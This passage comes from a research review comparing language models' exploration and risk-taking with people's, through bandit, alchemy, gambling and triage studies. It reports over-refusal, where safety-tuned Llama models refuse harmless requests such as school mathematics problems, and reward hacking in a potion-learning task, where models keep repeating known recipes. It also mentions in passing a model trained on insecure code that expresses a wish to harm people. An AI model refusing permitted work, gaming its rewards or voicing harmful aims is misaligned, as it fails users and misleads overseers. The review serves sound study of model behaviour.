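| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 13.5 | 0.09 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| o3-mini | 0.42 | 2.56 | 14.1 | 0.10 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.32 | −0.56 | 10.7 | 0.11 | −5.42 | 3,248 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.30 | 1.67 | 15.7 | 0.10 | −2.76 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 10.9 | 0.14 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
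| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 14.0 | 0.14 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.68 | 1.40 | 14.7 | 0.06 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

With fixed payoffs, the three standard models show no directed exploration, and their choices are noisier than people's. The reasoning models mix directed and random exploration as people do, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 weight uncertainty more than twice as heavily as people. The reasoning models have slightly more regret than people, by about one poor choice per game, perhaps because ten rounds leave little time to use what they learn from exploring.

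With drifting payoffs, φ is negative for every model and positive for people. This fits a caution explanation, which predicts wariness of uncertain options, but a player who overlooks the drift can also get a negative φ. UCB, which by design always favours uncertain options, has a φ of −9.98, lower than any model in the table. UCB treats payoffs as fixed, so it gives results from 100 rounds ago as much weight as recent ones. The fitted formula assumes that players know about the drift and grow less sure of any arm they leave alone, which makes players who overlook the drift appear to avoid uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that the models, like UCB, concentrated their choices on a few arms by about round 50 and only later adjusted, which fits this reading.

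The human φ also depends on whether the formula accounts for people's strong habit of repeating their last choice (ρ = 5.45). When the researchers left that habit out, the human φ in the drifting game fell from 0.88 to 0.16, too close to zero to count as a clear bonus, while the models' values stayed strongly negative. Reasoning closed most of the gap in points. People, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 gave up about five points per round, compared with ten to twelve for the standard models.

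### Two equally good planets

Some models barely explore even in a much simpler game. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play space explorers who choose between planets X and Y in search of gold. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition and replied with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing.

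In one version, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. In a 2019 study by Dan and Loewenstein, people playing a game of this kind split their choices about evenly, 49% to 51%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. They were not given the space-explorer prompt, so differences in instructions or payment may explain part of the contrast with the models.

The models' averages can look just as balanced even when most individual runs are one-sided. At one setting DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time on average, but the standard deviation was 45 points, close to the maximum of 50, so in most runs it chose one planet almost every time. Under the strictest settings, the models chose the same planet at least four-fifths of the time in 90 to 97% of runs. After a round without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. The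 models nearly always began with planet X, and finding gold there early was often enough to keep them on it.

The planets were equally good, so the models found about as much gold by returning to the same planet as any other player would. But a player cannot know in advance that the planets are equal, and one who has found little on X has good reason to try Y. Repeatedly returning to a planet where three visits in four fail is also odd behavior for a cautious player.

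The strict settings apply to decoding, in which software uses the model's probabilities to choose a reply. At a temperature of 0, the software always chooses the most probable reply. Higher temperatures make less probable replies more likely to be chosen. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least probable replies. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not change the overall pattern. At 2, with no replies excluded, DeepSeek switched after about 15% of failures, but it also switched after 9% of successes.

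Raising the temperature did clearer harm in a version where one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. Under strict decoding, the models chose the better planet in 95 to 98% of rounds. At a temperature of 2, Gemini switched planets after 51% of failures and 32% of successes, and its successes fell from 74 to 50 per run. Wang, Ward and Zhang attributed the fall to invalid replies, but only about 2% of replies were invalid. Most of the fall must have come from worse choices, because a higher temperature adds random exploration without directing it anywhere useful.

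The researchers also fitted a learning model in which each result moves the player's estimate of a planet's value part of the way towards that result. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and then choose almost deterministically. The second conclusion is doubtful. The researchers capped the parameter for determinism at 5, and nearly every fitted value reached the cap. If gold counts as 1 and nothing as 0, a player at the cap who values X at 0.25 and Y at 0 would still choose Y 22% of the time, far more often than the language models switched. A simple tendency to repeat choices, which the learning model leaves out, would explain the behaviour better.

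### Discovering elements in Little Alchemy 2

The video game *Little Alchemy 2* offers far more options than a bandit task, which has only a handful. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them in pairs to create new elements, which can then be used in further combinations. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared five models with records from 29,493 human players in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*.

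They separated two reasons to choose an element. One is uncertainty, which is high for elements that the player has seldom used:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number that used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element has a U of about 2.1 and one used 20 times has a U of about 0.5. The other reason is empowerment, the value of an element for making further elements. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. For a pair of elements A and B, the measure is

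E(A, B) = P(success) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

The pair's empowerment is therefore high if it will probably work and will probably yield something useful later.

Within 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average. Llama 3.1 8B found 9, Llama 3.1 70B found 25, GPT-4o found 35, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human level. Lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online, so o1 may have remembered some, but GPT-4o had presumably seen such lists too.

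A regression on the players' choices showed that the standard models favoured little-used elements but gave almost no weight to empowerment, meaning whether a discovery would open up others. People used both, and o1 gave more weight to each than people did. So the standard models explored in a directed way here, whereas they seemed to do the opposite in the drifting bandit. Higher temperatures made them repeat fewer old combinations, but most of the new ones failed, and the weight on empowerment did not change. A prompt with explicit strategic hints raised GPT-4o's average to 43, level with the human average, but the improvement was not statistically reliable.

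Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.1 70B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into separate features. The feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73), the one that best predicted the choice was in layer 1, and the one for empowerment appeared only in layer 72 (0.55). They infer that the model chooses before it has computed what the choice could lead to. Switching off the empowerment feature made the model rely on empowerment even less, so the feature does affect choices. The inference about timing is weaker, because the model gives its answer only after the last layer. The empowerment feature could also appear later simply because an element's future value takes more computation than how often it has been used.

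### Gathering evidence and choosing goals

In most bandit tasks, every choice both earns a reward and provides information, so a poor result could come from trouble with seeking rewards or with gathering information. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two with a game in which the player tries to identify a special button among four. The special button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player names the special button after 2 to 15 presses, which earn nothing. In each round, the game blocks up to three buttons at random. Under these rules, the best way to gather evidence is to press the available button that looks most likely to be the special one.

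A perfect player would succeed in 67.8% of games. The 50 human participants succeeded in about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. People gathered evidence almost perfectly, losing only 1.5 percentage points at that stage, but lost another 5.8 by misjudging what they had seen. Models with extended reasoning lost more by choosing buttons poorly (5.1 points) than by misjudging the evidence (2.9 points). All the models gathered evidence less well than people, and the difference was statistically reliable in all but one condition.

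GPT-5 without extended reasoning shows the fault most clearly. Even late in a game, the button it pressed had only about a 25% chance of being the special one, as if it had chosen at random. The model tried unfamiliar buttons readily enough, but it failed to use what it had already seen to choose the next one.

In all these games the researcher sets the goal, but in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) players choose their own. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, which has two or four ingredients. Some recipes share hidden parts, so learning one can help with another. A surprise test at the end covers every potion. The 175 human participants earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so they learned largely out of their own interest.

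People gradually worked out the recipes and then brewed each potion in turn, as if rehearsing. They chose the same potion twice in a row in 54% of rounds and an easy potion in 61%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did both more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the learning rounds but did worse on the test, because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model collects success messages but learns little.

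The pattern held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, when they told models to act like the student participants, and when they let the newer GPT-5.4 play on screen as people had. Written reasoning reduced the drop in GPT-5's test scores but left its choice of goals much the same.

Either a fear of failure or a simple preference for reward would produce this repetition, so the result does not show which is responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to fit into either account. It chose easy potions about as often as people did, cycled through its goals as they did, and scored almost perfectly on the potions it had practised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, had reported by far the least thrill seeking on the 5DCR. Pro's humanlike exploration is evidence against the idea that a shared training recipe made the whole family timid.

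### Other reasons for exploring too little

None of these experiments compares a model before and after safety tuning, though researchers have made that comparison with a related two-option task from CogBench, a set of psychological tests for models. The experiments show that models can explore too little for reasons unrelated to danger.

Weak tracking of uncertainty is the best supported of these explanations. When Zhang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 to think out loud in the game with fixed payoffs, its φ rose from −0.22 to 2.55. The prompt did not change the model's training, so any caution the training had produced was still there. The same prompt moved GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro only slightly above zero, so it does not help every model equally. Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models and found that extended reasoning, compared with little reasoning, cut the loss from poor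 evidence-gathering by 3.0 points and the loss from misjudgment by 10.9.

The wording of a task can also affect how well models choose. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a three-armed bandit without noise, so a single try revealed an arm's exact payoff. Regret ran from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3-32B did about as well. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the game. OLMo 3.1 32B reached 1.00 in one story, while Gemini stayed below 0.3.

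Models also explored far more when every payoff was negative, even though the gaps between the arms were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned from text what a normal reward looks like, and try another arm when a payoff falls below it. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs, but a general reluctance to try unknown options would not depend on the names of the arms. Instructions can also affect exploration. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 and other older models explored better when the prompt told them to find out which arm was best than when it told them to pull the best arm.

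A third possibility is that a model produces too little variety. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out that raising the temperature varies the wording of a reply but may not change the action. In their 500-round bandit task, Llama 3.1 8B never chose the best arm in the second half in 18 of 20 runs at temperature 0 and 17 of 20 at temperature 1. They then had the model propose several actions at once and sampled among them, widely at first and more selectively later. With this method, every run chose the best arm at least once in the second half, and regret fell from 90 to 29 without further training. Tuning may contribute to the problem because it can narrow the range of a model's outputs, which would be a loss of variety rather than an aversion to risk.

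Finally, training for reward can itself make a model greedy, meaning it picks whichever option looks best so far. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models to play bandits, some by having them copy worked examples of UCB and others by reinforcement learning. One version earned a reward each time it chose what UCB would have chosen. The table shows the 7B model's results in 64 test games of 300 rounds.

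| | Rounds on the best arm | Rounds on the arm with the highest average so far | Games in which it gave up the best arm for good by round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before bandit training | 63% | 65% | 0 |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 86% | 97% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 81% | 95% | 3 |

The trained model earned more on average than before, but in six games it stopped choosing the best arm and never returned to it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how UCB's choices change over a game. Early on, its bonus often makes it choose an arm other than the one with the highest average. Later the bonuses are small, UCB nearly always chooses the arm with the highest average, and a model can collect most of its reward by doing the same.

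In its written reasoning, the model usually stated a different bonus, one that depends only on how many times it has drawn the arm. When the researchers trained it on a different bandit, its bonus was a constant divided by the square root of the number of draws, as in the example of A and B. If A keeps averaging 60 and B keeps averaging 55, a player with that bonus will draw B at most 16 times, because after 16 draws B's score is 60 and A's is always higher. UCB would return to B, because its bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing. The training data contained nothing about harm or danger. After instruction tuning but before this training, the model had not given up on the best arm in any test game.

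## Gambles and risky decisions set beside human choices

A player who avoids an option may dislike risk or may have misjudged how risky the option is. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations by asking players both how dangerous a situation was and what they would do. They gave three tasks to 100 people and six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4.

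### Separating attitude from perceived danger

In every task, the player rates the danger from 0 to 100 and makes a decision, which the researchers convert to a score from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest).

| Task | What the player does | What the player rates | What counts as caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | Steers a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind | Danger of the environment, after the flight | More moves up or down, relative to moves forward, while the wind blows |
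| Clinical triage | Watches a simulated patient's vital signs and assigns a level of urgency | Risk to the patient | A more urgent level |
| Investment | Studies 60 past prices of three assets and divides money among them | Risk in the market | Less money in the most volatile asset |

For each player and task, Sun and colleagues fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how likely each of the five decisions is at any danger rating. Averaging the decisions by their probabilities gives a curve, E(x), where x is the rating divided by 100. The curve falls as x rises, because players act more cautiously when they see more danger. The measure of risk attitude is the area under it:

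A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A player who always made the most cautious decision would score 1, and a player who always made the boldest would score 5. If two players both rate a patient's risk at 70, but one calls the case an emergency and the other lets the patient wait, the second player's curve is higher at that point. Because their ratings are the same, the difference cannot come from how much danger they saw.

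This works only if players use the rating scale the same way. Suppose two models make identical decisions about every patient, but one rates each patient's risk 20 points higher. Its curve lies further to the right, so the area under it is larger and the model counts as bolder. A model that habitually gives high ratings would look bolder in all three tasks for the same reason.

The drone task has its own problems. Players rate the danger after seeing a summary of their collisions and remaining battery, so a careful flight can itself lower the rating. The wind pushes the drone left or right, along its route, so moving up or down cannot cancel the push. Some moves counted as caution may just be detours around walls.

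### A narrow band near the human average

People in the study ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered in a narrow band near the human average. The models showed no general shift towards caution.

Some of the narrowness is expected, since six models are unlikely to cover as wide a range as 100 people. Each model also completed 100 trials per task, whereas people had at most 15 minutes, so the estimates for individual people are probably noisier and therefore more spread out. Sun and colleagues attribute the narrow band to alignment training, which they think averages over the preferences of the many people who give feedback. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that one cannot tell from behaviour alone where the differences between models come from.

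They also found that most models kept their place relative to one another. In the table, rank 1 is the most cautious. The last column shows how often a model made its most common decision when its danger rating was about the same, based on a separate set of 90 repeated trials per task.

| | Drone | Triage | Investment | Consistency of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 99.7% |
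| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 80.3% |

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017), but only after excluding Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With all six models included, the published ranks give a W of about 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10, which is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

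Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks, which is hard to put down to chance even though the sixth was excluded because it didn't fit. If each task ranked the six models at random, some group of five would keep the same order in all three at most about once in 2,400 attempts. It is less clear how far the finding extends. The sixth model went from one end of the ranking to the other, so a hospital could not safely assume that a model which is cautious with investments will be cautious with patients. The stable order might also reflect stable habits in using the rating scale.

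### Bets on a hidden coin

Betting games don't need a rating scale, because the player can see the odds. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a gold coin. The player guesses the colour of the coin's box and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of their current score. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people, mostly young adults at two Chinese universities, over 64 rounds of the task.

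All five models chose the more common colour almost every time. People often chose the rarer one, especially when the split was only six to four. When the odds were that close, people bet only around 25%, and they bet much more as the odds improved, while the models' bets changed far less.

| | Usual bet | Fitted risk aversion, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | about 90% | lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 90% | lower |
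| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 60% | lower |
| GPT-4o | mostly below 50% | higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | mostly below 30%, rising at the best odds | higher |

Betting 90% on a six-to-four chance may look like a blunder, but it comes close to maximising the expected score. If p is the chance of guessing correctly and f is the share of the score that the player bets, one round multiplies the score on average by

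1 + f(2p − 1)

At six to four, the chance of winning is 0.6. A bet of 25% multiplies the score by 1.05 on average, and a bet of 95% multiplies it by 1.19. Whenever the chance of winning is above one half, the largest bet gives the highest expected score.

The typical result is very different, because one wrong guess after a 95% bet loses nearly the whole score. Over five rounds at six to four, an average run has three wins and two losses, which shrinks the score to 1.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.02 of its starting value. A few lucky runs with no losses pull up the average score. An agent with logarithmic utility, the γ = 1 case of the CRRA formula, would bet a share of 2p − 1 if it could choose any amount, which is 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one. People change their stakes in a similar way, which is what moderate risk aversion would produce.

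By this measure, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly indifferent to risk, Claude was bolder than people, and GPT-4o and Gemini were more cautious than people. All five are finished assistants that their developers had tuned, so the generalisation that tuned models are cautious fits only two of them. Li and colleagues point out that failing to adjust bets to the odds is a recognised sign of disordered decision-making in people, but a model that maximises its expected score has no reason to adjust them. The people also earned money based on their scores, while the models had nothing at stake.

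### Answering for people in four cities

GPT-4o looks much more risk-averse in a study that asked it to predict other people's choices. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lottery questions that earlier researchers had put to 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and told the models to answer as that person. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers kept the majority answer.

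They then estimated γ, the CRRA measure of risk aversion, where 0 is risk-neutral and higher values mean more aversion. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, they tried prompts in both English and Chinese.

| | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | – | 0.80 | – |
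| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

One set of Sydney questions offered a choice between an even chance of 20 or 0.5, worth 10.25 on average, and a guaranteed 8, 6 or 4. At the respondents' average γ, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 7.3, so a person with that γ would take the 8 but would gamble rather than take 6 or 4. The gamble is worth 5.6 at o1-mini's γ and 1.7 at GPT-4o's γ, which is less than any of the three guaranteed sums.

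Song and colleagues conclude that both models are more risk-averse than people. GPT-4o was more risk-averse in all four cities, but o1-mini was more risk-averse in only three and less so in Hong Kong. The differences between cities are hard to interpret because the questions varied. Sydney and Hong Kong used the same questions, with prizes 100 times larger in Hong Kong, but Dhaka and Nanjing each used different ones. The γ estimates for GPT-4o rank the four cities in the same order as those for people. The model may have known something about local attitudes, or some sets of questions may produce higher values of γ regardless of who answers them.

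Switching to Chinese moved every estimate further from the respondents' own, although Chinese was closer to their daily language. The change was large only for GPT-4o in Nanjing, where risk aversion increased, with γ rising from 0.36 to 0.95. For o1-mini in Hong Kong, risk aversion fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models understood Chinese less well because they were trained mostly on English text.

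The larger difficulty is that these answers are predictions of what other people would choose. A model that would accept a gamble itself might still expect a taxi driver in Dhaka to refuse it, and γ would then reflect the choices the model expects from taxi drivers, not its own.

### One model with several risk attitudes

Two more studies tested GPT-4o, so readers can see how much the task matters when the model stays roughly the same. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), researchers from the bank NatWest and University College London asked it to think step by step and name the smallest sum it would accept in place of a gamble. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, A or B.

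| | What GPT-4o had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* | Put a price on a gamble after written reasoning | Almost exactly neutral |
| Buchanan and Foster | Choose a portfolio with one letter | Risk-averse |
| Li and colleagues | Bet part of its score, over 64 rounds | More risk-averse than people |
| Song and colleagues | Answer as a given survey respondent | Much more risk-averse than people |

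No single level of caution accounts for all four rows. The reasons probably lie in how the tasks differ.

**Written reasoning and the form of the answer.** A model that works through a gamble in writing tends to calculate its expected value, and can then give that number as its price. A one-letter answer leaves no room for this. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study were risk-averse, though by very different amounts. The researchers scored each portfolio as

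V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary, and β is the model's risk aversion. The estimates of β run from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.007. Take a choice between a safe portfolio (μ = 4, σ = 10) and a risky one (μ = 8, σ = 30). The two are equally good when β is about 0.0047, so Qwen would choose the risky portfolio and GPT-4o the safe one. But if the choice is between a 5% return with a deviation of 10 and a 12% return with a deviation of 20, every one of the twelve would take the riskier option. Buchanan and Foster had no human participants, so their results show aversion to risk without showing whether people have more or less of it.

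The position of the options also affected models' choices. When the two portfolios were identical, several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly always chose the one in a particular position. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting each pair in both orders. If a study always lists the safe option first, a model that tends to choose the first option could appear cautious. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two.

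In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of options, sometimes stating the odds and sometimes listing 20 or 100 past payoffs. One pair was an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. With both versions combined, leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximises expected value. Conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, stayed below 0.5. When the odds had to be worked out from past payoffs, conversational models moved much further from expected value, while most leading reasoning models moved less. People moved closer to it.

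Li and colleagues also gave their five models, and a separate group of 120 people, the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from experience which of four decks of cards pay well in the long run. In this task, the three models that had bet boldly (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude) gave more weight to losses than people did, and GPT-4o gave them about the same weight as people did. A model that looks bold when it knows the odds can therefore look sensitive to losses when it has to learn them.

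Ge and colleagues asked each question in isolation, so losing one gamble did not affect the next. In the Cambridge task, a loss shrinks every later bet. A player who wants the highest expected score and treats each round as the only one has no reason to bet less, but a player who considers how a typical series of rounds will end has a good reason to. The two players would get different scores for risk aversion even if they agreed about every gamble taken on its own.

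A model may imitate descriptions of human choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B how people had responded to a series of coin tosses, then offered the models the same bets. In one version, most people had refused to risk losing $5 for an equal chance of winning $6, an example of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models became loss-averse even when the prompt called this tendency a bias. When the prompt contained scientific papers on loss aversion, the models tended to show a stronger bias if the paper reported a stronger one.

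The experiment with papers is the less surprising one, because the models were told to use only the information in the prompt. Still, the results suggest a source of human-like caution unrelated to safety. Base models learn from text that includes a great deal of research on how people avoid losses, and they could pick up the habit there. However, Yechiam and Tarabeih put the descriptions in prompts and did not trace any effect to training data.

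*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* gave GPT-4o personas based on the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people. Openness to experience had the largest effect. The more open the persona, the less risk-averse the model was towards gains (a correlation of 0.63), as in people, though no persona made it seek risk when it stood to gain. The older GPT-4-Turbo became more risk-averse overall as openness rose, so a persona's effect doesn't carry over reliably even between models from one company. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o role-play prompts, some of which described a risk-taking or risk-averse person, but its general pattern of betting stayed the same. How easily a persona changes the answer may depend on whether the model is asked for a price or a bet.

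The same choices can lead to different conclusions depending on which equation researchers fit to them. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles. Both contain a parameter σ that corresponds to 1 − γ in the CRRA formula, so a value of 1 is risk-neutral and lower values mean more risk aversion over gains. In the usual version, the estimate for people was 0.04, far more risk-averse than any of the leading language models. In the other version, which allows players to be more erratic about losses than about gains, the estimate for people was 0.87, about the same as for most language models.

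The two versions fitted the data about equally well, but 0.04 is not a plausible value for a person. Leaving aside the formula's other parameters, someone with that value would sell a 50% chance of winning $100 for far less than a cent. The usual version cannot properly separate a dislike of losses from erratic choice when every outcome is a loss, and Ge and colleagues think this distorted the estimate. Song and colleagues fitted only one formula, so the gap they found between models and people may also depend on that formula.

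### Why the cause remains open

Models and people chose differently in these tasks, but not in a consistent direction. Sun's models were near the human average, Li's fell on both sides of it, and Song's were mostly more risk-averse than the people they imitated. In Ge's three gambles, models and people differed most clearly in how closely they followed expected value, and no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Those gambles resemble ones that psychologists designed to draw people away from expected value, so the gap might be smaller with other gambles.

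Almost all of this evidence comes from finished models, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one training stage. The exception comes from Ge and colleagues, who also tested versions of the open Olmo 3 models saved at different stages of training.

Differences in risk-taking between assistants may come from reasoning training rather than safety tuning. Ge and colleagues compared open models with versions trained for mathematical reasoning and found that the reasoning versions consistently came closer to expected value when the odds were stated. This fits the Cambridge results, in which the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, placed the largest bets. Such versions differ in more than their mathematical training, so these results don't prove that the training is the cause, but any test of safety tuning would have to hold reasoning ability constant.

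The Cambridge bets limit how much safety tuning can explain for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The largest bet allowed was 95%, so even if their base versions would have bet the maximum every time, all their later training together lowered their bets by at most about five percentage points. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, later training could have had a large effect or none.

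## How tuning could make a model cautious

The claim that safety tuning made a model cautious could refer to at least four processes. Only one of them requires training data about harm.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals. Developers usually mix in ordinary requests with normal answers, so that the model stays useful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

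L = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary requests)

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the answer in the training data, and α sets how much the refusals count.

Developers usually regard a harmful answer as a worse mistake than a needless refusal. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule for decisions with unequal costs. Applied to refusals, the rule is to refuse once the probability that a request is harmful reaches

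τ = cost of a needless refusal / (cost of a needless refusal + cost of a harmful answer)

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, τ is 0.1, so the model should refuse even a request that is 90% likely to be harmless. Refusing minimises the expected loss, so it is not risk aversion in the economist's sense, though it may look timid. This rule also gives the model no reason to turn down a bet for points, because such a bet has almost no chance of harming anyone.

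A model may learn to refuse certain wording instead of learning to estimate harm. Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite those requests to remove the harmful intent and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. With α at 0.2, the model refused 71% of the rewritten requests, up from 4% before training. When the researchers reworded them further, so that the example asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office, the model still refused 45%.

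Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain how safety tuning can make a model too cautious even when every training example has the right answer. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and in Llama 2 7B the harmful examples all pushed in much the same direction, so their effects added up. This shared direction was closer to the one that would make the model refuse harmless requests that looked risky than to the one that would make it answer them. Training on the harmful examples could therefore make the model more likely to refuse these harmless requests.

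Refusals can also spread to requests that do not look risky, because the model has learned to refuse out of habit rather than in response to danger. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's probability of refusing ordinary prompts rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety training. In one of Xue's tests, Llama refused no school mathematics problems before retraining and 96% of them afterward. When the researchers replaced about 22,000 general examples of normal answers with 248 based on the rewritten harmful requests, the refusal rate fell to 1%.

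If this mechanism explains the caution, the caution should weaken as the wording becomes less like that of harmful requests. After refusal training, a model might discourage someone from climbing a cliff, but it should still choose between two slot machines as it did before. If those choices changed, that would count against this explanation, unless the model had begun to refuse everything.

### What raters reward

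Preference tuning could also make a model cautious if raters prefer cautious answers and the reward model, which predicts their judgements, learns the same preference.

The evidence suggests, however, that RLHF makes models hedge less. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements that expressed doubt −1.86. Human raters were also biased against expressions of doubt. Models trained with RLHF used more words of certainty than of doubt, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were stated with doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

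An answer can recommend a cautious choice without hedging, such as "Keep the money in a savings account." Raters may like such advice because it is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research in which annotators tended to favour answers that a base model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

Researchers could distinguish a preference for the familiar from a preference for safety by testing cases where the familiar choice is riskier. For example, financial advisers commonly tell young people to hold shares for retirement, although shares vary more in value than cash. Tuning should make a model more willing to recommend shares if raters reward convention, and less willing if they reward safety. Researchers could also test the reward model directly, by having it score bold and cautious recommendations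 of equal length and confidence.

### A careful character

Tuning also teaches a model to answer as a particular character, the helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that a base model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, each training answer is evidence about what kind of character would give it. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also express a wish to harm people, since a person who writes such code is more likely to express that wish. By the same reasoning, thousands of patient, even-tempered answers would suggest a character who avoids thrills.

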